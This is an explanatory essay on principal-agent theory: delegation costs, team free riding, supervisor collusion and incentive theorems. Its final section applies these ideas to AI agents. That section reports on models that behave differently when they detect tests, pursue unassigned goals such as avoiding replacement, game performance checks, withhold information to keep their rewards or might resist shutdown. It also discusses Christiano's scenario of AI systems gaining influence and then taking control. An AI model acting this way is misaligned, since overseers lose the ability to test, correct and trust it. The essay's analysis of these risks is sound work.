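They found that the greater difficulty of delegating in India accounts for 11 per cent of the gap in income per head between India and the United States. The same difficulty would do even more harm in the United States, because American firms are larger and depend more on hired managers. Better delegation would therefore help India more if other obstacles to growth, such as poor access to loans, were also removed.

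The 11 per cent comes from modelling a hypothetical Indian economy with American delegation. Its accuracy depends on how well the results from a few textile plants describe the rest of the country. The figure also covers anything that makes outside managers less useful, which could include poor training as well as theft, so it does not measure the cost of dishonesty alone, although the textile owners' fears suggest that dishonesty is part of it.

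### Inherited trust and growth

Richer countries tend to have more trusting people, but people may become more trusting because their country grows rich. To separate the effect of trust on growth from the effect of growth on trust, Algan and Cahuc (2010), in *Inherited Trust and Growth*, studied Americans whose ancestors came from other countries, and whose trust still resembles that of people in the country their family left. Economic growth in Italy after a family emigrated should not affect how much its American descendants trust others, so the descendants' trust can be used as a measure of Italian trust that is unaffected by that growth.

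The trust levels of people whose ancestors emigrated early in the twentieth century indicate how much trust parents passed on then, and those of later emigrants' descendants indicate how this changed. Algan and Cahuc used these differences to estimate trust in about two dozen countries for 1935 and 2000. Comparing each country with itself at the two dates removes the effect of anything that stays the same, such as climate. Countries where inherited trust rose more also had more economic growth.

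The study estimates that Africa's income per head in 2000 would have been more than six times as high with the level of trust that Swedish immigrants passed on to their descendants. This estimate extrapolates far beyond any change in the data and treats a whole continent as one country. Emigrants may also differ from the people who stay behind, and the American survey includes few descendants from some countries. The method also can't rule out that something else, such as schooling or political stability, changed between the two dates and affected both trust and income. The study makes it more likely that trust contributes to growth, but its estimate of how much is far less reliable.

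### Firms that never start

The shop owner will not open a second branch that could earn 30 a year if hiring a stranger to run it would cost her 40 in checks and losses. A branch that never opens needs no guards or auditors, so a country may have few of either because its people are afraid to go into business with strangers. This is another reason why guard labour is a poor guide to trust. The largest cost of distrust may well come from firms that stay within the family and trades that nobody attempts. American companies' audit fees come to about 0.06 per cent of national output, whereas Akcigit, Alp and Peters attribute 11 per cent of a very large gap in income to the difficulty of delegating. Even if their estimate is several times too high, that loss would still be larger than the audit fees.

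Some of that loss may be unavoidable. By Jensen and Meckling's standard, the missing branch is a waste only if some feasible arrangement would make it worth opening. Better records would be enough if they cut the cost of employing a stranger from 40 to below 30. They seem to have lowered the cost enough for some decisions in the textile firms. The whole country could take generations to become more trustworthy.

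## Why no general solution has been found for human agents

Every remedy described so far works in some jobs and fails in others, so most principals use several at once. People have long spent a lot on managing agents, and anyone who found a cheap remedy that worked for every kind of agent would profit from using it. No such remedy has replaced the usual mixture of supervision, bonuses, audits, rules and reputation, so probably none is available.

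The argument is somewhat persuasive, but spending is a poor measure of difficulty, and people may have reasons not to use a remedy that works. The argument also doesn't explain why a general remedy is so hard to find, which several theorems help explain.

### What the spending shows

People have certainly been trying to make agents trustworthy for centuries. Merchants worried about distant agents in the eleventh century, and Adam Smith worried about company directors in the eighteenth. The size of the effort is much less certain. The count of American occupations in 1970 put the share of workers engaged in it anywhere between 0.3 and 13 per cent. Even an exact figure would be little guide to how hard it is to make agents trustworthy.

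In the earlier example, the shop owner spends 6 on checks, which cuts her losses from 20 to 5. Suppose the same checks became more expensive.

| Price of checks | Owner spends | Remaining loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| As before | 6 | 5 | 11 |
| Twice as high | 8 | 8 | 16 |
| Four times as high | 0 | 20 | 20 |

The owner spends the most on checking her manager at the middle price, and nothing when her problem is worst. An owner who spends nothing may therefore have an honest manager, or may have no affordable way to check a dishonest one.

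Her spending also shows only the cost of the last bit of trust. At the original price, the first 2 she spends on checks save her 7, but the last 2 save only 3. In an economy with many supervisors, most of the problem may likewise have been cheap to deal with and the rest expensive.

Total agency costs can rise because delegation is getting easier. Suppose the owner could open six branches, which would earn 60, 50, 38, 34, 30 and 26 a year before the cost of checks and losses. If checks and losses cost 40 per branch, she opens two branches, and her agency costs total 80. If better records reduce the cost to 25 per branch, she opens all six, and the total is 150. Her agency costs have nearly doubled, but her profit has risen from 30 to 88.

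Something like this may have happened in the United States. Wallis and North estimate that transaction work within firms in industries other than trade and finance accounted for 37 per cent of the transaction sector's growth between 1870 and 1970. They also estimate that 56 per cent of the sector in 1970 served exchange between firms, and the rest exchange with consumers. An economy in which firms specialise and buy more from each other needs more of this work, even if each transaction becomes safer. The economist Robin Hanson, in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, considers it plausible that losses from imperfect agents grow roughly in proportion to how much people do.

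### Whether someone would have used a better remedy

A firm that found a cheap general remedy could undercut its competitors, but a government department has no competitors, and its officials do not bear the cost of its waste. Even private firms can be slow to adopt profitable methods, as the textile firms near Mumbai were.

The lack of a common remedy is stronger evidence that none exists if a good remedy would probably have spread. Suppose someone gives a 30 per cent chance that a cheap general remedy exists. If such a remedy would have had an 80 per cent chance of becoming common by now, its absence should reduce her estimate to 8 per cent. If it would have had only a 30 per cent chance, her estimate should fall to 23 per cent. She learns only about remedies that people could have used in the past, which excludes trip recorders in trucks, for example, for the period before they were invented.

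Law and morality rule out some remedies that might be effective. The owner could film her manager all day, read his private messages and follow him home. She could also make him agree to forfeit his house if he stole 100 from the till. Even a very small chance of detection might then deter him. Most people would not accept such a job, and most courts would not enforce such a contract. Harsh penalties can also make punishment less likely. In eighteenth-century England, people could hang for stealing goods worth 40 shillings from a house, and juries sometimes valued the goods at 39 shillings to spare the thief.

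Some of the cost would remain even if every agent were loyal, because principals disagree among themselves. For example, three sisters who own a shop might vote differently on what to do with the profits.

| Sister | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | Expand | Refurbish | Pay a dividend |
| Beth | Refurbish | Pay a dividend | Expand |
| Clara | Pay a dividend | Expand | Refurbish |

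Two of the three sisters prefer expanding to refurbishing, two prefer refurbishing to a dividend, and two prefer a dividend to expanding. Whatever a perfectly loyal manager does, a majority would prefer something else. The sisters need a way to settle the matter. Shareholders and voters need boards and elections for similar reasons, and improving the agent does not remove the expense of these procedures.

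No single remedy has displaced the others, although some have taken over particular jobs, as piece rates did at Safelite. Economists have not found a general remedy even in theory, where they can assume any contract they like. *Should they compete or should they cooperate?* (Martimort, Fleckinger and Roux, 2024) reviews five decades of agency theory and concludes that the best incentives depend on the organisation. Sometimes it should pay people for what they achieve as a group, and sometimes for doing better than their colleagues.

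### Teams that share what they produce

*Moral Hazard in Teams* (Holmström, 1982) showed that group pay has a weakness no formula can remove. Suppose *n* partners run a business whose output is the sum of their efforts. An effort of *a* costs the partner who makes it *a²/2*, so one more unit of effort costs him *a* and adds 1 to output. The surplus is therefore largest when each partner supplies one unit. Output is then *n*, the efforts cost *n/2*, and the surplus is *n/2*.

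If the partners share the output equally, each receives only *1/n* of whatever he adds, so he stops at an effort of *1/n*. Total output is then 1, however many partners there are, and the surplus is

*1 − 1/(2n)*.

| Partners | Effort of each | Surplus | Best possible surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.95 | 5 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.995 | 50 |

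Two partners lose a quarter of what they could have gained, and ten lose about four-fifths, even though luck plays no part in the outcome. Without luck, you can work out a single agent's effort from the outcome, but with a team you can work out only the total effort.

Neither unequal shares nor a bonus for reaching a target would solve the problem as long as the partners divide up everything they produce. *Moral hazard in teams* (Border, 2004), a set of lecture notes, explains why. Suppose all ten partners are supplying a full unit of effort, and one of them shirks just enough to reduce output by 0.01. This saves him almost exactly 0.01 in effort, so his pay must fall by about that much to deter him. Nobody can tell which partner shirked, so everyone's pay must fall by 0.01, or 0.1 in total. But output has fallen by only 0.01, and if the partners share all of it, total pay cannot fall by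 ten times as much.

The loss can be large in practice. *Incentives, Team Production, Transaction Costs and the Optimal Contract* used the payroll records of a copper mine that paid bonuses to teams. It compared the mine's estimated profits with what the mine could have earned with full knowledge of its workers' efforts. Incentive problems and free riding within teams accounted for two-thirds of the shortfall. The simple form of the bonus accounted for the rest, so a better formula could have recovered only about a third of the lost profit.

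Free riding depends on other people's work concealing the shirking. *The O-ring theory* describes production in which one person's failure spoils the whole result, as one faulty seal destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In a restaurant, either bad food or bad service can ruin a customer's evening, and the customer may not say which was to blame. If the owner punishes the whole staff whenever this happens, each of them knows that his own shirking will bring the punishment. In Holmström's example, by contrast, one partner's idleness reduces output only slightly.

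Partners who expect to work together for years can also enforce effort themselves. Suppose two partners agree that each will supply a full unit of effort for as long as the other does, which earns them 0.5 each per period. A partner who cuts his effort to 0.5 gains 0.125 once. If both then stop cooperating, he earns 0.375 in every later period, 0.125 less than under the agreement. He will keep the agreement if his discount factor is at least 0.5, and the same threshold applies in a partnership of ten.

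This works less well when output depends on luck, because partners may mistake a bad season for shirking and abandon a good agreement. It can also fail when partners have hidden information. *Information Sharing and Moral Hazard in Teams* (2017) discusses professional cycling teams, whose riders each know best how fit they are that day. The team needs them to be honest about their fitness and to ride hard for someone else. The sprinter Mark Cavendish complained that his team had worked for an unwell leader when he himself was strong.

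### An outsider who keeps the money

Holmström's theorem no longer applies if the partners do not have to share all the output among themselves. Suppose two partners agree that an outsider will pay each of them 0.8 if output reaches 2, and nothing if it falls short. If one supplies a full unit of effort, the other does better to work too, because he earns 0.8 for effort that costs him 0.5 and would otherwise get nothing. The partners produce the largest possible surplus, which is 1, and the outsider keeps 0.4 of it without monitoring either of them.

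According to Holmström, this gives firms whose owners are partly separate from their workers an advantage over partnerships. The owner is useful here because she can take money away from the whole team, rather than because she provides money or gives orders, as people usually think of owners doing.

The arrangement is fragile. If each partner expects the other to do nothing, neither will work, because reaching the target alone would cost him 2. The outsider also has a reason to make the team fail. Eswaran and Kotwal (1984), in *The Moral Hazard of Budget-Breaking*, suggest that this is why such schemes are less common than supervision, even though they would save the cost of supervising. The outsider could, for example, secretly offer one partner 0.9 to supply only 0.9 units of effort. Output would be 1.9, just short of the target. The bribed partner would earn more for less work, the outsider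 would keep 1.0 instead of 0.4, and the other partner would get nothing. A partner who foresees this will not work.

Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams*, found that Holmström's remedy does not generally produce the best effort when team members dislike risk. But their dislike of risk can also make the outsider unnecessary. Under what Rasmusen calls a "massacre" contract, low output leads to fines for every member but one, who receives the money. A member who shirks might lose little on average, since he could be the one who is spared, but the high chance of a heavy fine frightens him into working. Among contracts that leave all the money in the team, this one succeeds in the widest range of cases. However, few people would sign it, and it works only if team members have enough to lose.

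### Who watches the watcher

When a team's output doesn't show how much each person contributed, someone can watch them work instead. *Production, Information Costs, and Economic Organization* (Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz, 1972) gives the example of two men lifting heavy cargo into a truck. The weight they load does not show how hard each of them lifted, but someone standing beside them may be able to tell. However, the person watching might also avoid work, so someone would need to watch him too.

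The main difficulty with adding more supervisors is that each level is only as reliable as the level above makes it, and no one supervises the top level. Cost is a lesser difficulty, because if each level cost a tenth as much as the one below it, even an endless chain would add only 11 per cent to the cost of the work.

Alchian and Demsetz proposed that the person who monitors a team should keep whatever remains after the other members receive their agreed pay. Any shirking he overlooks then costs him money, so no one needs to monitor him. This arrangement describes a small firm whose owner works on the premises. It is also a version of selling the business to the agent, so it requires someone who can afford the firm and bear its risks.

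In a large company, thousands of shareholders receive what is left over, and they face the same problem as Holmström's partners. Suppose checking the chief executive's expenses would cost a shareholder 1,000 and increase the company's value by 50,000. A shareholder with 1 per cent of the shares would gain only 500, and so would not do it. Shareholders can appoint directors to check for them, but directors are agents too. Nobody receives the surplus of a charity or a government, so donors and voters have even less reason to watch closely.

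### When the supervisor and the agent collude

A supervisor may also monitor an agent effectively but accept payment to conceal what he finds. Jean Tirole (1986), in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, analysed this as a bargain between the supervisor and the agent.

Suppose a batch of coats costs a workshop either 300 or 400 to make, and only the workshop knows which. The shop owner pays 400 to be sure of getting her coats, so when the cost is 300 the workshop earns an agency rent of 100. She hires an inspector who can sometimes prove that the cost is 300, in which case she pays only 300. The workshop would give him up to 100 to hide his proof.

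To get an honest report, the owner must offer the inspector at least as much as the bribe is worth to him. If that is the full 100, she saves nothing by hiring him. Bribes are often worth less to the recipient than they cost the payer, because the two have to disguise them as meals or favours and cannot go to court if one of them breaks the bargain. If a bribe that costs the workshop 100 is worth only 60 to the inspector, the owner can match it with 60 and save 40. The threat of collusion still costs her 60, even though nobody pays a bribe. And if the inspector can forge proof as well as hide it, the reward gives him a reason to accuse an honest workshop.

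The workshop could instead pay the inspector not to look. Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, extend Tirole's model to cover this and find that the principal can ignore the danger if inspection is likely to produce information with little effort. The danger is greater when inspection takes a lot of effort and often finds nothing, because an inspector who has found nothing may not have looked.

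*Preventing Collusion Through Discretion* (1996) concluded that giving middle managers more discretion can prevent them from colluding with the workers below them, although a principal who fears collusion may want to give supervisors less power. This holds if collusion would harm the organisation and both the managers and the workers have hidden information. The paper suggests that this may explain why large public bureaucracies are usually less efficient than private corporations.

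*Decentralization and Collusion* (Baliga and Sjöström, 1998) studies two agents who work one after the other and know things that the principal does not. With enough money, the agents could pay each other to do whatever was best for them jointly, and it would not matter which of them the principal paid. Because their losses are limited, whom she pays does matter, and she can use this when deciding how to delegate. Remedies for collusion, like those for shirking, therefore depend on details such as who has money and who knows what.

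### Theorems in which the problem disappears

Under some assumptions, a principal can do as well as if she knew everything. In the 1970s James Mirrlees showed that very large, very rare penalties can come close to solving the problem of hidden action, even if the agent dislikes risk.

Suppose idling saves the manager effort worth 20 and lowers the shop's expected results by one standard deviation, the typical size of the swings that luck causes. These swings follow a normal distribution. The owner punishes him only if results fall more than a fixed amount below what she expects from a diligent manager, and she sets the penalty just high enough to deter idling.

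| Shortfall that triggers the penalty (standard deviations) | Chance if diligent | Chance if idle | Penalty needed | Average penalty for a diligent manager |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 50% | 59 | 9.3 |
| 3 | 0.13% | 2.3% | 935 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 0.00003% | 0.003% | 640,000 | 0.2 |

The penalties are measured by how bad they are for the manager, so they already account for his dislike of risk. As the owner reserves the penalty for more extreme results, it grows enormously, but a diligent manager is so unlikely to suffer it that its average burden on him almost disappears. The owner can then get full effort at almost no extra cost.

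No manager could pay a penalty of 640,000, and the effort at stake is worth only 20. The result also depends on the owner knowing exactly how likely extreme bad luck is. If a fire ruins the shop one year in a thousand, however hard the manager works, the largest penalty in the table would cost a diligent manager about 640 a year on average, so he would refuse the job.

Crémer and McLean (1988), in *Full Extraction of the Surplus in Bayesian and Dominant Strategy Auctions*, proved a similar result for hidden information. Bidders in an auction know what the object is worth to them and the seller does not, so they normally earn a rent. The paper identifies when a seller can take all of that rent by using what bidders know about each other.

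Suppose two people bid for a painting that each values at either 10 or 6, with equal probability. They have similar tastes, so each thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that the other values it the same. The higher bidder wins and pays the lower bid, so neither gains by bidding anything other than his true value. Someone who values the painting at 10 has a 20 per cent chance of facing a rival who bids 6, in which case he gains 4. His rent is therefore 0.8 on average. Someone who values it at 6 gains nothing.

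Now the seller makes each bidder accept a bet before he can take part. He pays her about 1.07 if his rival bids 10 and receives about 0.27 if his rival bids 6.

| Bidder's own value | Average gain from the auction | Average loss on the bet |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 |

The bet costs a bidder exactly the rent he expects to earn. His own bid does not affect the bet, so he still has no reason to lie. On average, the seller receives the painting's full value to the bidder who values it most, although she did not know either bidder's value in advance.

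The bets have to be much larger when the bidders' values are less closely related. If the chance that their values match is 51 per cent instead of 80, a bidder has to pay about 50 when his rival bids 10, for a painting worth at most 10 to him. At 50 per cent no bet will work. *Extraction of the surplus in standard auctions* (2003) cites a proof that the full result fails if bidders dislike risk or have a limit on what they can lose. Bidders can also defeat the scheme by colluding. If both value the painting at 10 but agree to bid 6, one gets it for 6 and both collect on their bets.

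The seller must also know what each kind of bidder believes about the others. Bets can separate people who value the painting differently only if they also have different beliefs about their rival. If some people who value it at 6 are as sure of a high-bidding rival as people who value it at 10, they will expect to lose just as much on the bet and stay away. Economists had shown that full extraction is possible in almost all cases within a standard class of models. Heifetz and Neeman (2006), in *On the Generic (Im)Possibility of Full Surplus Extraction in Mechanism Design*, found that this result depends on the class chosen, and that full extraction is not typical in broader classes that allow bidders with different values to hold the same beliefs.

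### The conditions that would have to change

These theorems show that neither hidden action nor hidden information is always an obstacle by itself. The difficulty arises when they combine with other conditions, such as limited wealth, and a general solution would have to change at least one of them.

| Change | Remedy it would allow | What the remedy would still need |
|---|---|---|
| The principal can see everything the agent does | Pay tied to conduct | Proof that a court would accept |
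| Courts can establish any fact the parties know | Contracts that depend on those facts | Someone to foresee what may happen |
| Agents have unlimited wealth | Large deposits and penalties | Protection against false accusations |
| Agents do not mind risk | Giving the agent the full gain or loss from his decisions | Enough money to cover his losses |
| The principal can choose what the agent wants | An agent who needs no incentives | Principals who agree, and a way to check what the agent wants |

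Other factors make the problem easier or harder but don't determine whether a solution exists. *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* lists several from the economic literature, including impatience, agents who are hard to replace, and agents who can easily coordinate with each other.

People have sometimes changed one of these conditions in a particular job. For example, trip recorders let trucking companies see and prove how fast their drivers went. A hospital cannot use a recorder to determine whether a surgeon made the right decision, and even complete footage of an operation would be of limited use to a patient who does not know what the surgeon should have done.

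Societies also keep some of these conditions on purpose. Bankruptcy law and limited liability limit how much people can lose, which weakens deterrence but lets them start a business without risking everything they own. Abolishing these protections would make some agents more careful but many others unwilling to act for anyone.

Principals have the least control over what agents want. An employer can choose among applicants, train them and try to earn their loyalty, but cannot decide what they will care about. Developers try to decide what an AI agent will care about by training it, so its preferences may not be fixed in the same way.

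## Whether the same limits hold for AI agents

Suppose the shop owner replaces her manager with an AI agent that chooses suppliers, places orders and sets prices. She still can't be sure it does what she wants, though for different reasons.

| | Human manager | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Aims | Largely fixed before she hires him | Shaped by its developer's training |
| Record of his or its actions | Patchy | Often complete |
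| Trial before hiring | A few weeks | Thousands of tests on copies |
| Reasons for a decision | He can explain them, perhaps dishonestly | Its written reasoning may not match how it decided |
| Pay | A wage, perhaps with a rent | Running costs, which go to the supplier |
| Punishment | Dismissal, fines, shame | No obvious equivalent |
| Faults | Vary from one manager to the next | Recur in every copy |

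### What training and testing change

A manager already has his own interests when the owner hires him. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, argues that an AI agent has no inherent values, because people program its objective. On this view, a conflict arises only because nobody can specify an objective completely and correctly. But Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, cite experiments in which language models acted on goals that nobody had explicitly given them, such as avoiding replacement.

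The shop owner picks from agents that other companies have trained, and those companies have commercial interests too, so she does not decide what her agent pursues. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, gives the example of a customer whose agent negotiates a price with a seller's agent when the same company built both.

Training removes one limit on incentives. In theory, enormous but rare penalties nearly solve the problem of hidden action. They are useless against a manager who could never pay them, but a developer can take any number of points off an AI system's score. The system still has to receive the penalty in training to learn from it. An idle agent would incur the largest penalty in the earlier table only about once in 30,000 attempts, so a short training run might never include it.

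Hidden action is also less of a problem when an agent automatically records everything it does. Developers know what data went into its training, and they can run experiments that nobody could run on a person. Kolt describes a study in which researchers built deceptive agents to test whether safety measures worked on them.

Records help less with hidden information, such as whether forty coats was the right number to order. Many agents write out intermediate steps before they act, but these may not reflect how the system reached its decision. Developers can read every number inside the system, but Rauba and colleagues note that it is hard to work out what computation the numbers carry out.

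Suppose the developer tests an agent on 1,000 purchases and finds nothing wrong. The true rate of bad purchases is probably below 0.3 per cent, which still allows for up to 3,000 bad ones if copies of the agent make a million purchases. This limit also holds only if the agent behaves the same way in tests as in real work. In some of the research that Rauba and colleagues cite, models tried to infer whether they were being tested and changed their behaviour accordingly. If the agent recognises nine tests in ten and always behaves well in those, only the other 100 tests are informative, and the limit rises from 0.3 to 3 per cent.

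Thorough testing of an AI agent is worthwhile because the result applies to every copy, but every copy also shares any fault that the tests miss. If each of 1,000 human shop managers has a 1 per cent chance of stealing in a given year, about ten will steal that year. If 1,000 copies of an AI agent share a 1 per cent chance of the same fault, nothing happens in most years, but about once in a hundred years every shop loses money at the same time. The average loss is the same, but an insurer could cover ten thefts a year much more easily than 1,000 losses at once.

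Shared faults also weaken the rule that two people must sign each payment. In the earlier example, a second signature cut the chance of approving a false invoice from one in ten to one in a hundred, but only if the two people made mistakes independently. A second copy of the same AI agent will usually make the same mistake as the first, so the chance stays close to one in ten.

### Whether more capable agents cause larger losses

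In 2019 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, described how people might gradually lose control of their societies to AI systems. Trial and error works well for goals that people can measure quickly. A system can learn to persuade Bob to vote for Alice by trying many messages and counting the results, but it can't learn this way whether electing Alice would help create the society he wants. Christiano expected machine learning to widen the gap between what is easy to measure and what people care about. Companies would increase profits by manipulating customers, and law enforcement would reduce complaints while giving people a false sense of security.

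He also thought that some systems might come to seek influence, as corrupt bureaucrats do, and game any standard people used to check them. Eventually society might depend on so many of these systems that it could not recover if they failed together.

Hanson replied in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* that the literature on agency does not support Christiano's fear. He accepted that more capable agents might take more in rents as they produced more, but Christiano's argument required the losses to grow fast enough to leave people worse off. Economic models usually assume that agents reason perfectly, yet the rents and losses in these models are modest. Hanson gave the example of a rich twelve-year-old, perhaps a king, who has to hire people to run his kingdom. He doubted that the child would do worse if the available advisers became cleverer, and he thought anyone who considers AI an exception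 has to explain why.

Christiano answered that the same models also assume that the principal reasons perfectly. He added that the young king is worse off if a neighbouring king gets much cleverer advisers, because he then has to leave more decisions to his own advisers. The shop owner could face a similar problem. Suppose she earns 60 a year by running the shop herself. Once her rivals use AI agents, she would earn 30 without an agent and 50 with one. She would then lose 20 a year by doing without an agent, even though competition has not made the agent any less loyal.

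In 2020 Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson examined the principal-agent literature and concluded that it offers little evidence either way. Christiano told them that his scenario did not require unusually large agency rents, because AI systems might earn ordinary rents for years and later use the influence they gained to take control. Agency models measure how much an agent gains from a job, not what he does with those gains afterwards. They would not count the owner's loss as an agency rent if a manager bought a gun with his wages and shot her.

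Carlier and Davidson also considered sudden accidents with extremely capable systems. In nearly all the models, the principal knows every action the agent could take. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagines people asking a machine to reverse the acidification of the oceans. The machine finds a chemical reaction that works but uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere. A model in which the principal already knows about that reaction cannot show how likely she is to overlook it.

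This assumption matters because a principal who understands her options can always refuse to delegate, so delegating never leaves her worse off on average. Carlier and Davidson looked for models in which the principal reasons less well than the agent, and asked several specialists in contract theory, but found only two such models.

Most principal-agent models also assume that contracts are enforceable, which might not be true for an agent that no court or police force could control. Carlier and Davidson gave this objection less weight because they expected people to stop using AI systems if they could not enforce contracts with them. But people would have to notice the problem in time, and an agent that behaved well until it had enough influence to escape enforcement would give them no reason to stop.

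Hanson objected that critics could dismiss any theory by noting that it makes assumptions. Human principals often fail to foresee what their agents might do. If models that ignore this missed much of what happens in real firms, economists would have had good reason to write better ones. Carlier and Davidson had set aside models of unforeseen actions because the models' conclusions follow almost directly from their assumptions. Hanson pointed out that the same is true of supply and demand, which is still useful.

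His argument is most convincing for AI agents that are only somewhat more capable than the people who use them. Patients already rely on doctors who know far more than they do, and most of them benefit. But patients also have other doctors, courts and licensing boards to protect them. Experience with human agents is a much weaker guide to AI agents that could outwit all of these as well. The agency literature therefore can't rule out a catastrophe, though this doesn't make one likely.

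### The training reward as an incomplete contract

Many AI systems learn by trial and error from a reward, a score for how good each result is. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe this reward as an incomplete contract. Designers leave gaps in it for much the same reasons that people leave gaps in contracts. For example, designers leave out goals that nobody yet knows how to teach an AI system, just as people leave out contract terms that no court could verify.

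In one of their examples, a robot earns a reward for each box it moves across a room. After training, someone puts a vase in its path. The reward covers only boxes, so the robot knocks the vase over. A worker paid for each box would walk around the vase, even if her contract didn't mention it. She would assume an implied term against breaking things, since she might have to pay for the vase, lose her job or feel ashamed.

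A longer list of rules would not be enough, because whether it is wrong to break the vase depends on the circumstances. If the boxes hold medical equipment for injured people, most of us would tell the worker not to worry about the vase. We might change our minds if the patients considered the vase sacred and believed that breaking it would slow their recovery. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that an AI agent needs to predict how the people around it would judge an action, and to count their disapproval against it.

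Language models learn from so much human writing that a current AI agent could probably predict that people would object to a broken vase. Predicting such objections therefore looks easier than it did in 2019. But the agent might still give the objection too little weight if its reward depends on moving boxes quickly.

Gaps in a contract also lead to renegotiation. A manager may want money before he agrees to new terms. Similarly, an advanced AI system that predicted a change to its reward might withhold information from its designers to keep the old one. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that designers might have to give such a system a reason to accept the change. They also suggest that a system's willingness to ask for human help would be a sign that it is well aligned, if human intervention is worse for a badly aligned system than for a well aligned one. They call these ideas speculative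 because nobody knows whether such systems will exist.

### Pay, monitoring and punishment

Kolt doubts that the usual ways of managing human agents will work well on AI agents. A share of the profits motivates a manager because he wants money. An AI agent pursues whatever its training has led it to pursue, so a bonus has no effect unless that includes money. Developers could train it to value having its own money, but Kolt cites the philosopher Matthew Oliver's objection that this would create the conflicts of interest that agency law tries to solve.

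The lack of pay may matter less than it seems, because training influences an agent's behavior much as pay does, with some of the same faults. A developer who rewards an agent for closing customers' complaints quickly may get one that closes them without solving anything, much as a bonus for speed led the building contractor to work carelessly. The owner can change a contractor's bonus herself, but she usually has to rely on the developer to change an AI agent's training.

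Paying an agent also does not make it competent. Kolt argues that AI agents often cause harm because they cannot do an unfamiliar task, as when a customer service agent gives the wrong information about a company's policies. An agent's mistaken beliefs can also complicate incentives. Yılmaz, Villin and colleagues (2026), in *Contracting with an Agent Under Model Mismatch*, simulated a principal who pays an agent that misjudges the results of its actions. The principal had to promise higher payments to get the actions she wanted, but she still did better than with a well-informed agent because the agent earned less than it expected. This result applies only to agents that respond to payment.

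AI agents are hard to monitor because they work so fast and on such a large scale. An agent may do more in an hour than its owner could read about in a week. Some decisions, such as how to run an online shop, are hard to judge even with a full record. Kolt cites the legal scholars Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price, who point out that it is circular to ask people to check systems designed to improve on human performance.

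The threat of dismissal works on a worker who would lose a rent (*R* in the earlier model). If an AI agent does not value staying in use, its *R* is zero and the threat has no effect. If training made it value staying in use, the threat might work, but the agent would also have a reason to resist being switched off. Fines and prison have similar drawbacks.

The law can still punish the people and companies behind an agent. Some scholars Kolt cites argue that developers may care a lot about their reputations and could train their agents to take those reputations into account. Familiar penalties such as damages and lost business do deter developers. But a court has to establish what caused the harm, which is one reason Kolt wants better records of what AI agents do.

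Punishment does not settle whose wishes an agent should follow. An agent that runs an online shop exactly as its owner wants may charge some customers unfairly high prices. LaCroix gives the example of software that predicts crime from biased records of past arrests. Even if the software does what the police want, the communities it affects most have the least opportunity to correct it.

### How wages and prices restrain AI agents

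A firm that cannot pay or punish its AI agent may still get some help from the market. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) models an economy in which every firm has a fixed amount of AI capacity, *A*. The firm's AI agent puts part of it into useful work and diverts the rest, *b*, to an unauthorised task, such as passing a performance test without solving the intended problem. The owner knows what the agent values but cannot control how it uses the capacity.

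The agent values both the firm's expected profit and a score from the unauthorised task. It chooses *b* to maximise

*mΠ(A − b) + ψ log(1 + b/b₀)*.

*Π* is the firm's profit, which depends on how much capacity remains for useful work, and *m* is the share of profit the owners expect to keep. *ψ* is the weight on the score, and *b₀* sets how quickly the gains from further diversion shrink. The agent stops diverting capacity when one more unit would reduce expected profit by as much as it would add to the score.

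If agents everywhere divert more, there is less useful AI work to combine with labour, so firms want fewer workers and wages fall. Cheaper labour makes the remaining AI work more profitable, which gives the agents a reason to divert less. With the numbers in Pinter's main example, halving useful capacity raises the profit from one more unit of it by 59 per cent if wages stay the same, and by 74 per cent once they have fallen. Falling wages therefore strengthen the agents' reason to divert less, but most of that reason comes from useful capacity becoming scarcer.

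The restraint weakens if diversion also makes a disaster more likely for every firm, for instance because agents damage systems that many firms share. Pinter assumes that a disaster happens with probability

*q = 1 − e^(−ξX)*,

where *X* is total diversion and *ξ* sets how strongly the risk responds to it. If a share *ρ* of output survives a disaster, the owners expect to keep *m = 1 − (1 − ρ)q* of their profit. The agents' scores do not suffer, so as the risk rises, profit counts for less in their choices than the score does. They then divert more, which raises the risk further.

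The same economy can therefore have several outcomes. In the main example, a disaster destroys 99 per cent of output, and three levels of diversion are consistent with what agents expect. Pinter reports these levels in the first column, and the other figures follow from the equations. Output would be 1 if the agents diverted nothing.

| AI capacity diverted | Chance of disaster | Output without a disaster | Average output, allowing for disasters |
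|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 14% | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| 35% | 83% | 0.92 | 0.16 |
| 87% | 99% | 0.66 | 0.015 |

When agents expect little diversion, they see profits as fairly safe and divert little, but when they expect a lot, they see profits as almost worthless and divert most of their capacity. The middle outcome is unstable because a small error in expectations tends to grow until the economy reaches one of the other two.

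The possible outcomes depend on *ψ*, the weight on the score. When *ψ* is below about 0.017, the agents divert nothing, even though they do not want exactly what the owners want. When it is above about 0.027, the only possible outcome is very high diversion. An economy just below this upper limit could have little diversion, but a slight increase in *ψ* past the limit would then cause very high diversion.

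Each firm ignores its own small effect on wages and on the common risk, so firms may install more AI capacity than is good for everyone. But Pinter also gives a two-industry example in which firms in one industry install too little. More AI in the device industry increases the supply of devices, which makes software relatively scarce and raises its price. The software firms' agents then divert less, and total diversion falls. A tax on AI capacity could therefore help in one industry and do harm in the other.

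Paying to check agents does not necessarily make people better off either. When every firm does it, wages rise and useful AI work becomes less profitable, which undoes some of the improvement.

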